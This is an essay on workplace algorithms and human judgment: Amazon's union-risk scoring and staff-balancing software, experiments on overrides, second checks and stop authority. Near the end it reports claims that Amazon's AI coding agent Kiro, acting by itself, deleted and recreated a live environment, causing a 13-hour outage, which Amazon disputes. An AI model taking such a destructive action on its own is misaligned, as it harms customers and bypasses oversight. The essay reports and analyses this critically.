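In July 2025, British Columbia's labor board certified the union Unifor at an Amazon warehouse in Delta without a vote, after finding that Amazon had committed unfair labor practices, including an unnecessary hiring spree meant to stop the union from qualifying. Sagan (2026), in *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity*, reports that Unifor then tried to use four internal documents, which Amazon had created partly to train managers, as evidence for further complaints. In May 2026 the board refused to allow this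 because those complaints had not mentioned training. It did not decide whether the training was lawful.

*How Amazon Busts Unions, In Its Own Words* (Fong, 2026) reports that Amazon asks everyone at a computer or workstation a daily question about their work, analyzes the answers with machine learning, and summarizes them for managers. It also reports that Amazon has a forecasting tool called Atlas, which scores each site's risk of union activity and other labor disruption from 100 to 900, with lower scores indicating higher risk. *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026) reports that Atlas uses "hundreds of data points", including answers to internal surveys and posts on Reddit, and that documents put 16 sites in the highest-risk tier.

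The list of sites in *Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) uses data from 2024 and records workers' complaints at each site. At a warehouse in Rock Tavern, New York, workers complained about pay, time off in bad weather and a shortage of harnesses, scanners and batteries.

Amazon told Breese that Atlas works only at site level, that the company doesn't track individual employees' opinions or union membership, and that the tool helps it see where people need more support. It also denied using Atlas to counter union activity, according to Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026). On the training, a spokesperson told Sagan that Amazon has followed the law, that employers may talk openly about unions, and that working directly with employees is best for them.

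Some of this is convincing. The scores do describe buildings, the training forbids managers from threatening, interrogating or spying on workers, and a company that learns about missing batteries can buy more. But part of the training clearly concerns individuals, since it teaches managers to find "informal leaders" who influence their colleagues and to talk to them often, in the hope that they will volunteer useful information.

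The documents also describe a higher Atlas score as "better" for the company's leaders, which is hard to reconcile with a tool meant only to find people who need support. A manager who sees a complaint about the pace of work could fix the problem, treat the site as a threat, or do both. Workers who suspect that complaints will get their site treated as a threat may stop answering honestly, and Amazon would then lose much of the information it asks for every day.

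In November 2026 an arbitrator imposed a contract at Amazon's Delta site, the company's first in North America with a collective agreement. The contract covers hundreds of workers and runs until November 2029. According to ABC News' *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (2026), Amazon objects that the workers never got to vote on the terms, that some are trying to remove the union, and that dues of up to C$1,064 in the first year could leave people with less money than before. Amazon also says the terms on wages, scheduling, layoffs and benefits are largely what its employees already had, and it has asked a court to overturn the order that imposed the contract.

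The union contract requires Amazon to give the union at least 14 days' notice before making a major change to productivity or rate expectations, to explain the change, and to ensure that it is safe, according to Unifor's *Amazon workers head into peak season with a union contract* (2026). Unifor mentions no cap on the rate, so the work may be as demanding as before, but workers will have at least two weeks to object to a faster pace through their union.

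## Local knowledge and the right to override

Workers at Amazon's Delta warehouse now get two weeks to object to a faster pace. Most instructions from software leave no time for that. A supervisor told to send two packers across the building has to decide within minutes whether to do it. The supervisor may refuse because they have noticed something that isn't in the data, but the pipeline view treats a refusal as noise. Such a refusal is an override, a person's decision to depart from what the software recommends or orders. Several companies have run experiments on whether overrides help.

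### What people on the spot know

Local knowledge is what people on the spot know that is missing from the system's data. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of it in 1945, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an argument against central economic planning. Planners can collect statistics, but Hayek thought much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. By the time such a fact reaches the planners, it may be worthless. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people who have the knowledge, and thought they could learn from prices what everybody else needed.

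Hayek was writing about whole economies, and his argument applies only partly to a warehouse. Pickers don't bid against each other for shelves, so there are no prices to coordinate them. A company with scanners also has much fresher data than a planning ministry had in 1945. His argument still applies to whatever the scanners don't record, but that shrinks as sensors improve.

The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that people learn some things only through practice and can't fully put them into words. Better sensors can't easily capture this knowledge, which he called *mētis*, a Greek word for practical cunning. For example, a captain who has crossed an ocean still hands the ship over to a local pilot to enter the harbor. Formal rules also depend on such knowledge to work. When Paris taxi drivers protested by obeying every rule in the traffic code, they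 brought the streets to a standstill. Scott's main cases are disasters, such as forced collective farming, so they show how badly planners can fail when they ignore practical knowledge, but not how often they do.

Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, the job as the procedure describes it, from work as done, what people actually do, for example when a tool is missing or a delivery is late. Erik Hollnagel, who popularized the terms, argues that the two always differ, and that people's small adjustments are why work usually goes well and occasionally why it goes badly. On this view, a departure from the procedure doesn't by itself prove that the worker or the procedure was wrong.

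### Amazon's load-balancing software

In June and July 2026, Business Insider published two reports, based on internal documents and messages, about software Amazon was testing to decide where warehouse employees work. The system, Full Facility Load Balancing, recalculates staffing about every three minutes and flags people to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Amazon's documents projected annual savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). That is about $28 per hour saved, which suggests that the projection counts wages saved and deducts little or nothing for problems that moving people might cause.

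The idea behind the software is sound, since a building can gain from sharing its staff in the same way that packers gain from sharing a queue. But many managers in the pilot didn't follow the recommendations. The July report, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarizes in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), describes managers who ignored the software, found ways around it or asked engineers to switch it off. Soon after Amazon first tried enforcing the recommendations, one manager asked for an immediate stop and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended enforcement within minutes.

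Managers complained that the software overreacted to brief dips in the number of packages. It moved people away from urgent work, and it sometimes stopped managers from reassigning staff who had nothing to do. One manager said its staffing changes left packages circling the building instead of being dealt with the first time.

The complaint about brief dips is plausible. Suppose it takes four minutes to cross the building and log in at another station. If packages slow down for eight minutes, a worker who leaves and comes back spends the whole dip walking and logging in. Software that recalculates every three minutes can detect the dip quickly, but it must also predict how long the dip will last. A supervisor who can see a truck backing up to the dock may predict that better.

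Another manager asked whether the system took into account that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, is far better at "chasing" (catching up on a backlog) than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and weighs less than 100 pounds. A manager who has watched both work may well know this, but it could also be a guess based on their age and size, in which case it is better left out of the software.

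These complaints fit the three situations in which, according to Chen (2022) in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, human knowledge can improve an algorithm's decisions even when data are plentiful: the algorithm lacks some knowledge of the field, its model of the world is wrong, or its data are contaminated. The software may lack information about the truck, and its model of how dips end may be wrong. Some managers had also contaminated its data by editing time records to hide hours, which is another way of gaming a measure.

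Hiding hours is hard to defend as a use of local knowledge. Some managers wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect output there. They had good reason to, because a manager who gives up two packers gets the blame if parcels then pile up, while the savings go to the whole building. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) remarks that it is difficult to make managers trust software's decisions while holding them accountable for the results. Managers in this position would probably keep too many people even if they knew nothing that the software didn't. But the extra people also provide slack, and some may be worth their wages on a day when three trucks arrive at once.

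In its documents, Amazon treated the overrides mainly as a compliance problem. It concluded that manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model's recommendations. A planning document stated, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," and one of the company's measures of success for that year was fewer manual interventions in staffing.

Amazon says the premise of the story is wrong. According to the company, it is testing the tools at a small number of US sites, managers still make the final decisions, and the software only gives them better information. It calls the projected savings inaccurate and hypothetical. It also says the quotations about enforcement come from an early planning document, the messages come from a few managers in a channel set up to collect feedback, and the problems they describe were neither widespread nor lasting.

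The point about the messages is fair, since people post in a feedback channel when something goes wrong, and their complaints don't show how often the software was right. The claim that managers still decide is harder to accept as a description of Amazon's plans, because a manager who has to ask an engineer to turn off enforcement no longer makes the decision.

Amazon had a similar experience in 2019, when it told managers at a warehouse near Seattle to rely on AutoFlow, a program that updated its staffing recommendations every 15 minutes. Early versions had sometimes put half a person at one station and half at another, BloombergQuint reports. AutoFlow also overreacted at first to modest changes in demand. Managers could step in when they saw a problem, but Amazon mostly wanted them to hold back so that the developers could learn from the failures. The manager of the shipping department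 thought his team did better than the software and found the order hard to accept.

### Measuring software that people override

One of Amazon's documents argued that the company could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is a real difficulty. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, 80 sound and 20 mistaken, and managers override 32 of the 100.

| Recommendations | Sound | Mistaken | Share sound |
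|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Followed | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Overridden | 16 | 16 | 50% |

The company sees results only for the 68 recommendations that managers followed, so the software looks 94% accurate when the true figure is 80%. If managers were worse at spotting mistakes, the same software would look less accurate.

With full enforcement, the company would see the results of all 100 recommendations and could better measure how often the software fails. But all 20 mistakes would take effect, and managers would have little reason to point out which recommendations looked wrong or why. The company would find out that packages had piled up without learning about the truck, so it would know less about how to improve the software.

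Between these extremes, managers could record every objection, with a reason, and the company could act on a randomly chosen half. In the example, it would find that the overrides are right half the time, even though only one recommendation in five is wrong. So the managers do know something, but half of their overrides do harm. Whether to allow overrides would then depend on whether a mistaken recommendation does more harm than a mistaken override. The company should exempt from the random selection any objection that someone might get hurt.

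Companies do run tests roughly like this. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied prices for 32,000 products in 12 countries and blocked some of the changes employees wanted to make to an algorithm's prices. To limit the business risk, they blocked only changes that were predicted to do badly. This was sensible, but it means the test can't show what the employees' better ideas were worth.

### Hidden methods in a phone factory

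Enforcement may also produce overrides that the company can't see. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a factory in southern China that employed 14,000 people and could make up to two million mobile devices a week. Managers could see across floors the length of several football fields, hat colors showed each person's role, and boards showed every line's hourly output. The company wanted this visibility so it could spot good methods and copy them quickly.

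Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Their new colleagues taught them a "ton of little tricks" that made the work faster or easier, and taught them to stop using the tricks whenever a manager came near. For example, workers were supposed to stick bar-code labels on circuit boards one at a time and later take each board out of its rack again to scan it. When nobody was looking, they scanned the labels before peeling them off the roll and handled each board only once. One student estimated that this made applying the labels at least four times faster.

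The factory paid workers a flat rate per shift, so they had little to gain financially. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and workers said they hid their methods because explaining them took time and could get them into trouble. A training coordinator with nine years at the factory said that workers who found something better didn't have "the kind of data they want".

They also hid less admirable practices. Some inspectors checked two phones at once, which may have been quicker but was not clearly as careful. One student watched a colleague write 240 on the hourly output board without looking at the count. A line with 13 stations had 17 workers, and the extra ones went to a rest area when important visitors came. Workers said they needed the help to meet their targets. If so, the factory's data made the targets look achievable with fewer people than they required, much as hidden hours would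 in an Amazon warehouse.

Bernstein then tested whether privacy would help. In a five-month experiment, the factory put curtains around a few randomly chosen production lines, so that workers could see each other but managers outside couldn't watch them. Output per hour on those lines rose by as much as 10–15%. Workers could use their faster methods all day, try out new ones and help a neighbor who had fallen behind.

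The experiment took place in one factory, where the lines still had to deliver working phones and somebody counted and tested them. Where a shortcut can injure someone, or where bad work doesn't show up at the end of the line, the same curtain could hide serious harm. Still, the experiment is a warning for a company that counts falling overrides as success. Overrides can fall because the software has improved, because managers have given up, or because managers have become better at hiding what they do.

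### Packers who choose a bigger box

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, used its workers' departures from packing instructions to improve those instructions. Its software specifies which box to use and the order in which to pack the items, so as to leave as little empty space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages.

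Packers depart from the software's instructions in two ways. In an "information deviation", the packer knows something that leads to a better solution, such as that a coat will squash into a smaller box. In a "complexity deviation", the packer can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly, perhaps because the items fit only if the packer turns each one the right way. Overall, the departures made packing slower, so packers were not generally improving on the software's instructions.

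The researchers trained a program to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the new system or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the new system reduced the share that packers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut average packing time by 4.5%. Olin Blog's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* puts the possible savings at more than $2.6 million a year.

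A packer who uses a bigger box than instructed may be making a poor choice, but the choice can still give the company useful information. If people keep failing to follow an instruction, it may be too hard to follow at the speed the job requires. Alibaba could learn this only because it recorded which box each packer actually used.

### Overrides and profit

Two experiments with retailers of vehicle parts gave nearly opposite results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested the effect of letting merchants, the employees who manage a retailer's range of products, override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products, for which the tool had a long sales history to learn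 from.

In the later experiment, merchants could change the sales forecast fed into an inventory algorithm, which did the rest. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that the merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. People may be more useful correcting the software's inputs than replacing its conclusions. A merchant may hear that a rival shop is closing, but is unlikely to be better than a computer at turning that into stock levels for hundreds of stores. This is only a plausible interpretation, since neither experiment directly compared the two kinds of override.

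The gains were also very uneven. In a web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues break down the results for about 17,500 products handled by 24 merchants. The most profitable fifth of products provided about 97% of the total gain, and in some of the less profitable groups the merchants' changes slightly reduced profits. Merchants could have skipped most of the less profitable half of established products without losing any profit, but they changed the forecasts for 79% of them, compared with 82% of the more profitable half.

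The appendix also gives an exact condition for when a change improves a forecast. Let *ε* be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus the demand that actually followed, and let *η* be the amount the merchant adds to the forecast. The new error is *ε* + *η*, and its variance is

Var(*ε* + *η*) = Var(*ε*) + Var(*η*) + 2 Cov(*ε*, *η*)

Var(*η*) is always positive, so every round of changes adds some noise. The changes help only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh that noise, so −Cov(*ε*, *η*) must be more than half of Var(*η*). In other words, more than half of the typical change has to correct a real error.

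Someone with real local knowledge can still make a forecast worse by adjusting it too much. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100, and a merchant who has heard about the rival shop raises this to 120. If sales turn out to be 112, the change reduces the error from 12 to 8. If they turn out to be 106, the merchant was right that sales would be higher, but the change increases the error from 6 to 14.

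In the experiment, Var(*η*) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065. The ratio of their magnitudes is 0.87, well above one half. When merchants changed a forecast by ten units, the software's forecast had needed to move nearly nine units in that direction on average. The formula leaves out any constant bias, which was tiny here. These merchants knew a lot and judged the size of their changes well, at least across all products taken together.

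### Distrust of software

People also override software for reasons unrelated to local knowledge. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described a pattern they called algorithm aversion. In their experiments, participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. After a mistake, they seemed to lose confidence in a model much faster than in human judgment.

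Amazon introduced AutoFlow unfinished and let it fail in front of the managers who had to use it. They may remember the half-employees long after the developers have fixed the error. Any company that introduces software this way has the same problem.

In 2018 the same three researchers reported a partial remedy. Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. A warehouse could try something similar by letting each manager keep one or two more people than the software recommends. That would limit the harm from a bad override and might make managers more willing to accept the rest of the plan. But forecasting for a small bonus in a laboratory is very different from running a shift, and a manager with trucks waiting may not be satisfied with one extra person.

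Outside the laboratory, some overrides seem to be habit. In a field experiment with a system that recommends orders to shops, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushing to order when it recommended none. This pattern is hard to explain by the managers' knowledge of their shops, since the system would have to be sometimes too early and sometimes too late.

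In American bail cases, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so a ban on overrides would have prevented some good decisions as well as many bad ones.

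### Drivers who leave the route

Delivery companies have dealt with overrides for years because drivers can ignore the route the software recommends. UPS began introducing its routing program, ORION, across the United States in 2013. Early versions calculated shorter routes that drivers could not or would not follow, partly because commercial maps lacked details such as private driveways and rear entrances. Drivers also work faster when they visit regular customers in a familiar order, but the shortest route could change completely from day to day.

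Drivers' objections helped make ORION, UPS's routing software, worth following. UPS corrected the maps and made the program balance distance against consistency. The company still expected drivers to follow the routes, and it credits ORION with saving about 100 million miles a year.

In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released data on 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers had completed in five American metropolitan areas, and challenged teams to predict the order in which drivers made their stops. Experienced drivers often departed from the planned order because they knew where they could park or which streets would be jammed. The winning team, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, noticed patterns such as drivers' tendency to finish one small zone before starting the next, and added them as rules to a program that searches for short routes.

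Software that imitates drivers will copy their habits along with their knowledge. A record of stops can't show whether a driver avoided a street because it floods or because of a quarrel with someone who lives there. Amazon had rated the routes for quality, which helps to filter out bad habits but not harmless ones. Once drivers have to follow the software exactly, their routes contain only information it already has, so the company will need some drivers to keep departing from the plan if it wants to learn about changes such as a new building site.

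### Telling knowledge from habit

An override is more likely to add information when the software has little relevant data. Merchants did best with growing products. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study of a large retailer, likewise found that managers improved forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were very uncertain. It also found that their discretion could do harm when stakeholders pressured them or they had the wrong incentives.

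What the person stands to gain therefore matters. The phone workers earned nothing extra by labeling faster, which makes it more believable that their method was better. A manager who always wants more staff for their own area deserves more skepticism, though not automatic refusal.

Overrides made from habit tend to follow the same pattern whatever the circumstances. Someone who delays every order or changes four forecasts in five is probably not responding to news about each product. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* found that local managers at a pharmacy chain went two months without using their freedom to set prices, then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs. If they had been acting on local information, their changes would more likely have differed from shop to shop.

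Companies can check many of these things if people override openly and give a short reason. If "a truck is arriving in five minutes" often turns out to be true, the company can connect the software to the dock schedule. Some missing information isn't worth collecting, because recording how fast Henry and Henrietta each clear a backlog, for example, would mean still more monitoring. A company could also give more freedom to people whose past overrides have turned out well, as a few of the bail judges' did. It would need many cases per person to tell skill from luck, and it would have to keep letting everyone else override sometimes to find out who else is good at it.

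## Catching errors: second checks and the power to stop

An override works only if someone spots a problem before acting on an instruction. Many mistakes aren't spotted in time, and organizations rely on a second check to catch them. On the packing line, the checker did this, but the line's figures made removing the checker look like a gain with no downside.

Whether removing the checker was a gain depends on how often the picker makes a mistake and how much a mistake costs. Suppose one order in 100 is wrong and the checker catches 80% of those. At 60 orders an hour, the checker catches about one error every two hours. If the checker earns $30 an hour, each error costs roughly $62 to catch. That is too much to spend on catching a wrong order of socks, but very little for a wrong order of insulin. A company that has already removed its checker may find this hard to calculate, because the checker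 also knew how often orders were wrong.

### What makes a second check independent

An independent check is a second inspection that isn't prone to the same errors as the first. Two pharmacists who read the same smudged prescription may misread it the same way, but calling the doctor would settle the question. For high-risk drugs, many hospitals ask a second nurse to work out the dose alone before comparing answers, because people tend to find an answer convincing once they have seen it.

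Software firms rely heavily on code review, in which other programmers read a change before it goes live. Imagine a firm that makes 100 changes a week, of which 5% are faulty. Two reviewers read every change, and each catches 60% of the faults. If *n* is the number of changes, *p* the share that are faulty and *m* the share of faults each reviewer misses, the number of faults that escape is

*n* × *p* × *m*² = 100 × 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.8 a week

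Now suppose the firm doubles its output to 200 changes a week without hiring reviewers. Each reviewer then has half as long per change and catches only 40% of the faults. The number that escape is 200 × 0.05 × 0.6², or 3.6 a week, which is 4.5 times as many as before. Extra volume alone would have raised the number only to 1.6, so most of the increase comes from hurried reviewing.

Squaring *m* assumes that the two reviewers' misses are independent, which is rarely true. Suppose half the faults are easy, so that each reviewer catches 90% of them, and half are hard, so that each catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but 25% of the faults get past both instead of 16%, because both reviewers tend to miss the hard ones, even if they have never met.

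The correlation *r* measures how much two reviewers' misses overlap. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the faults, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Faults escaping per week: 100 changes, 60% caught | Faults escaping per week: 200 changes, 40% caught |
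|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

In the bottom row, the second reviewer adds nothing, and the firm is paying two people for one check.

Overlap of this kind is common. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write versions of the same program, then ran a million tests on each version. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated. Working separately did not prevent shared faults, because people tend to make mistakes at the same difficult points.

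Adding a second reviewer can also make both reviewers less careful, because each relies on the other. If their catch rates each drop from 60% to 40%, 1.8 faults escape from 100 changes even with no overlap, compared with 2.0 for one careful reviewer working alone. The firm would be paying for a second review of every change to stop one more fault every five weeks.

### The power to stop

Finding a fault helps only if someone can act on it. Stop authority is the recognized right of a worker or system to halt work when something looks wrong. In Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord above the line, which lights a signal to call a team leader. The line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. The company traces the idea to a loom, designed by its founder's father, that stopped automatically when a thread broke.

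Letting assembly-line workers pull a cord when they spot a fault works because faults get harder to fix the further they travel. Tightening a bolt takes seconds while the car is still at the station. If nobody notices until 300 more cars have gone past, someone has to find and check all 300. But the cord only works if there is enough slack for a team leader to respond and workers believe that pulling it won't count against them.

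General Motors closed its factory in Fremont, California, in 1982. Former workers recalled that they could be fired for stopping the line, so they let cars with obvious defects go by. In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened the plant together, rehired many of the same people and gave them a cord they could pull to stop the line. Quality soon came close to that of Toyota's plants in Japan. The cord was not the only cause, since Toyota also changed the training, the teams and the management, but the improvement makes it hard to blame the old defects on the workers.

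Organizations can also learn from mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

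In 1976 the United States set up a national system for reporting such near misses. NASA runs it because pilots would be reluctant to confess to the regulator that can suspend their licenses. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, since it also depends on how willing people are to come forward. If a warehouse manager sets a target of fewer near misses, workers will probably report fewer of them, even if the warehouse is no safer.

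### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that more checks don't always make a system safer. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he wrote that serious accidents are bound to happen occasionally in systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't step in before trouble spreads.

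Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They then cut back the emergency cooling because they thought there was too much water. Each failure was small, and the safety equipment had contributed to the operators' confusion. On this view, adding another alarm can do harm by making the system harder to understand.

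A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied why some organizations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and organizations like these came to be known as high-reliability organizations. People there paid close attention to small failures, backed each other up and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. The psychologist Karl Weick tells of a seaman who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship halted flight operations and sent the planes in the air to land elsewhere. The next day the seaman's commander praised him in front of the crew.

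The two schools disagree about whether good organization can make up for a dangerous design. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to settle this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining the safety record of American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Although the armed forces had money, discipline and several layers of backup, he found many more close calls than the public knew about. The safety systems themselves caused some of them. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. A defender of the other school could answer that none of the close calls led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

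Neither theory offers much support for running a company at full speed. Removing slack makes a system more tightly coupled, which is Perrow's second condition. The high-reliability organizations avoided accidents by spending heavily on training, spare staff and practice. Aircraft carriers, unlike most companies, could spend this money without losing customers to cheaper competitors. Coupling is easier to loosen in software than in a reactor, because a company can release a change to 1% of its customers first and withdraw it if something breaks. This delays the full release by a few hours.

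### How warnings become normal

Checks can also weaken while everybody follows the rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers had expected that hot gas would never damage these rings, but they found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analyzed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. As the shuttles kept coming back safely, the engineers came to accept somewhat worse damage too. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against flying in such cold weather, but they couldn't prove their case and managers went ahead.

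Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that NASA had mostly followed its own procedures, and that each decision had looked reasonable next to the previous one. Many people had assumed that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. Staff at the bank in Oliva and Sterman's study similarly came to see hurried service as normal, though the stakes were lower.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose serious outages occur in one week out of 1,000 under a careful review process and one week out of 100 under a careless one. The chance of getting through half a year without a serious outage under the careless process is 0.99²⁶, or about 77%. Most firms that switched from the careful process to the careless one would therefore see six good months, and could easily conclude that the old reviews had been a waste of time.

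### AI-written code and the people who review it

AI coding tools put this kind of pressure on reviewers because they make code much faster to write than to check. DORA, a Google research program that surveys software teams every year, measures how quickly teams deliver changes (throughput) and how rarely those changes cause failures or need urgent repair (stability). In its 2024 report, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% drop in throughput and a 7.2% drop in stability. In 2025, with nearly 5,000 respondents, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

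Teams had apparently learned to deliver more with AI tools before they learned to keep the results working. The data are correlations from people's reports about their own teams, so they can't show that AI caused the instability. But Google sells AI coding tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate their drawbacks.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analyzed records from about 10,000 developers in 2025. On teams that used AI heavily, developers completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more changes, and the changes were much larger. Review became the bottleneck, with the time spent on it rising 91%.

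CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, compared 320 open-source changes written with AI to 150 written by people. It found about 1.7 times as many problems in the AI-assisted ones. CodeRabbit used its own product to count the problems, and it gains if customers worry about AI-written code, so this figure needs more caution than Google's.

All three studies concern tools from 2025 or earlier, and newer tools make fewer mistakes. But a lower fault rate may not be enough. In the review example, suppose AI halves the share of faulty changes to 2.5% but doubles the number of changes to 200. The reviewers still face five faults a week, but have half as much time for each change. If each reviewer now catches 40% of the faults, 1.8 escape each week, more than twice as many as before AI.

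Reviewers also need long stretches of concentration. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells workplace monitoring software. In that analysis, time spent on focused, uninterrupted work fell 9% after people adopted AI tools, while time on email and messaging more than doubled. The increase in email and messaging doesn't fit with the randomized trial described earlier, in which an AI assistant reduced time spent on email. People who adopt new tools by choice may also have been getting busier anyway.

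*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo from Amazon's senior engineers, acknowledges that counts of code changes and reviews are "deeply flawed" measures because they are disconnected from what matters, although it says that measures of AI use have so far correlated well with the results the company wants. A count of reviews is an especially risky target because the quickest way to complete a review is to approve the change without reading it.

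### Amazon's outages, December 2025 to March 2026

The best-documented dispute about AI and missing checks concerns a series of failures at Amazon. The first was in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. For 13 hours, customers in mainland China could not use a tool that shows what they are spending. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes by itself, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

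Amazon blames user error. It says someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or without one. The failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon says it then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

That defense is partly fair, because software can't delete what it has no permission to delete. But a person about to delete a live system has several chances to hesitate or ask a colleague, while an agent with the same permissions may go straight ahead. Amazon later required a check by a second person, in effect accepting that it was worth the delay.

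The *Financial Times* also said that AI tools had been involved in a second AWS disruption. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a different part of Amazon. So there seems to have been a second incident, though the two sides disagree about whether it affected AWS.

The failures in March 2026 were much larger and hit Amazon's shopping site, which had four high-severity incidents in a single week. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives figures from internal documents that several news outlets had reported. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and the fault led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. An outage on March 5 lasted nearly six hours and reportedly led to another 6.3 million lost orders. Customers couldn't check out,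 see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Amazon said the cause was a "software code deployment".

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the technology behind Amazon's site, told staff by email that the site's availability had "not been good recently" and asked them to come to a weekly meeting that was normally optional. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting on March 10. The note described a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" and a "high blast radius", meaning that each one did widespread damage. The contributing factors it listed included new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

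Roytburg, citing the newspaper, which had seen both versions, writes that somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion alone doesn't show whether executives wanted to hide an embarrassing cause or someone looked into the incidents and decided that the draft was wrong.

Treadwell also announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site, after the company had spent years making code easier to release. This was a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it, and changes also had to pass automated reliability checks.

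Amazon says much of the coverage was false. By its account, the outages reviewed at the meeting were unrelated to each other, none involved AI-written code, and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company describes the meeting as a routine weekly review and notes that the *Financial Times* corrected some of its first report.

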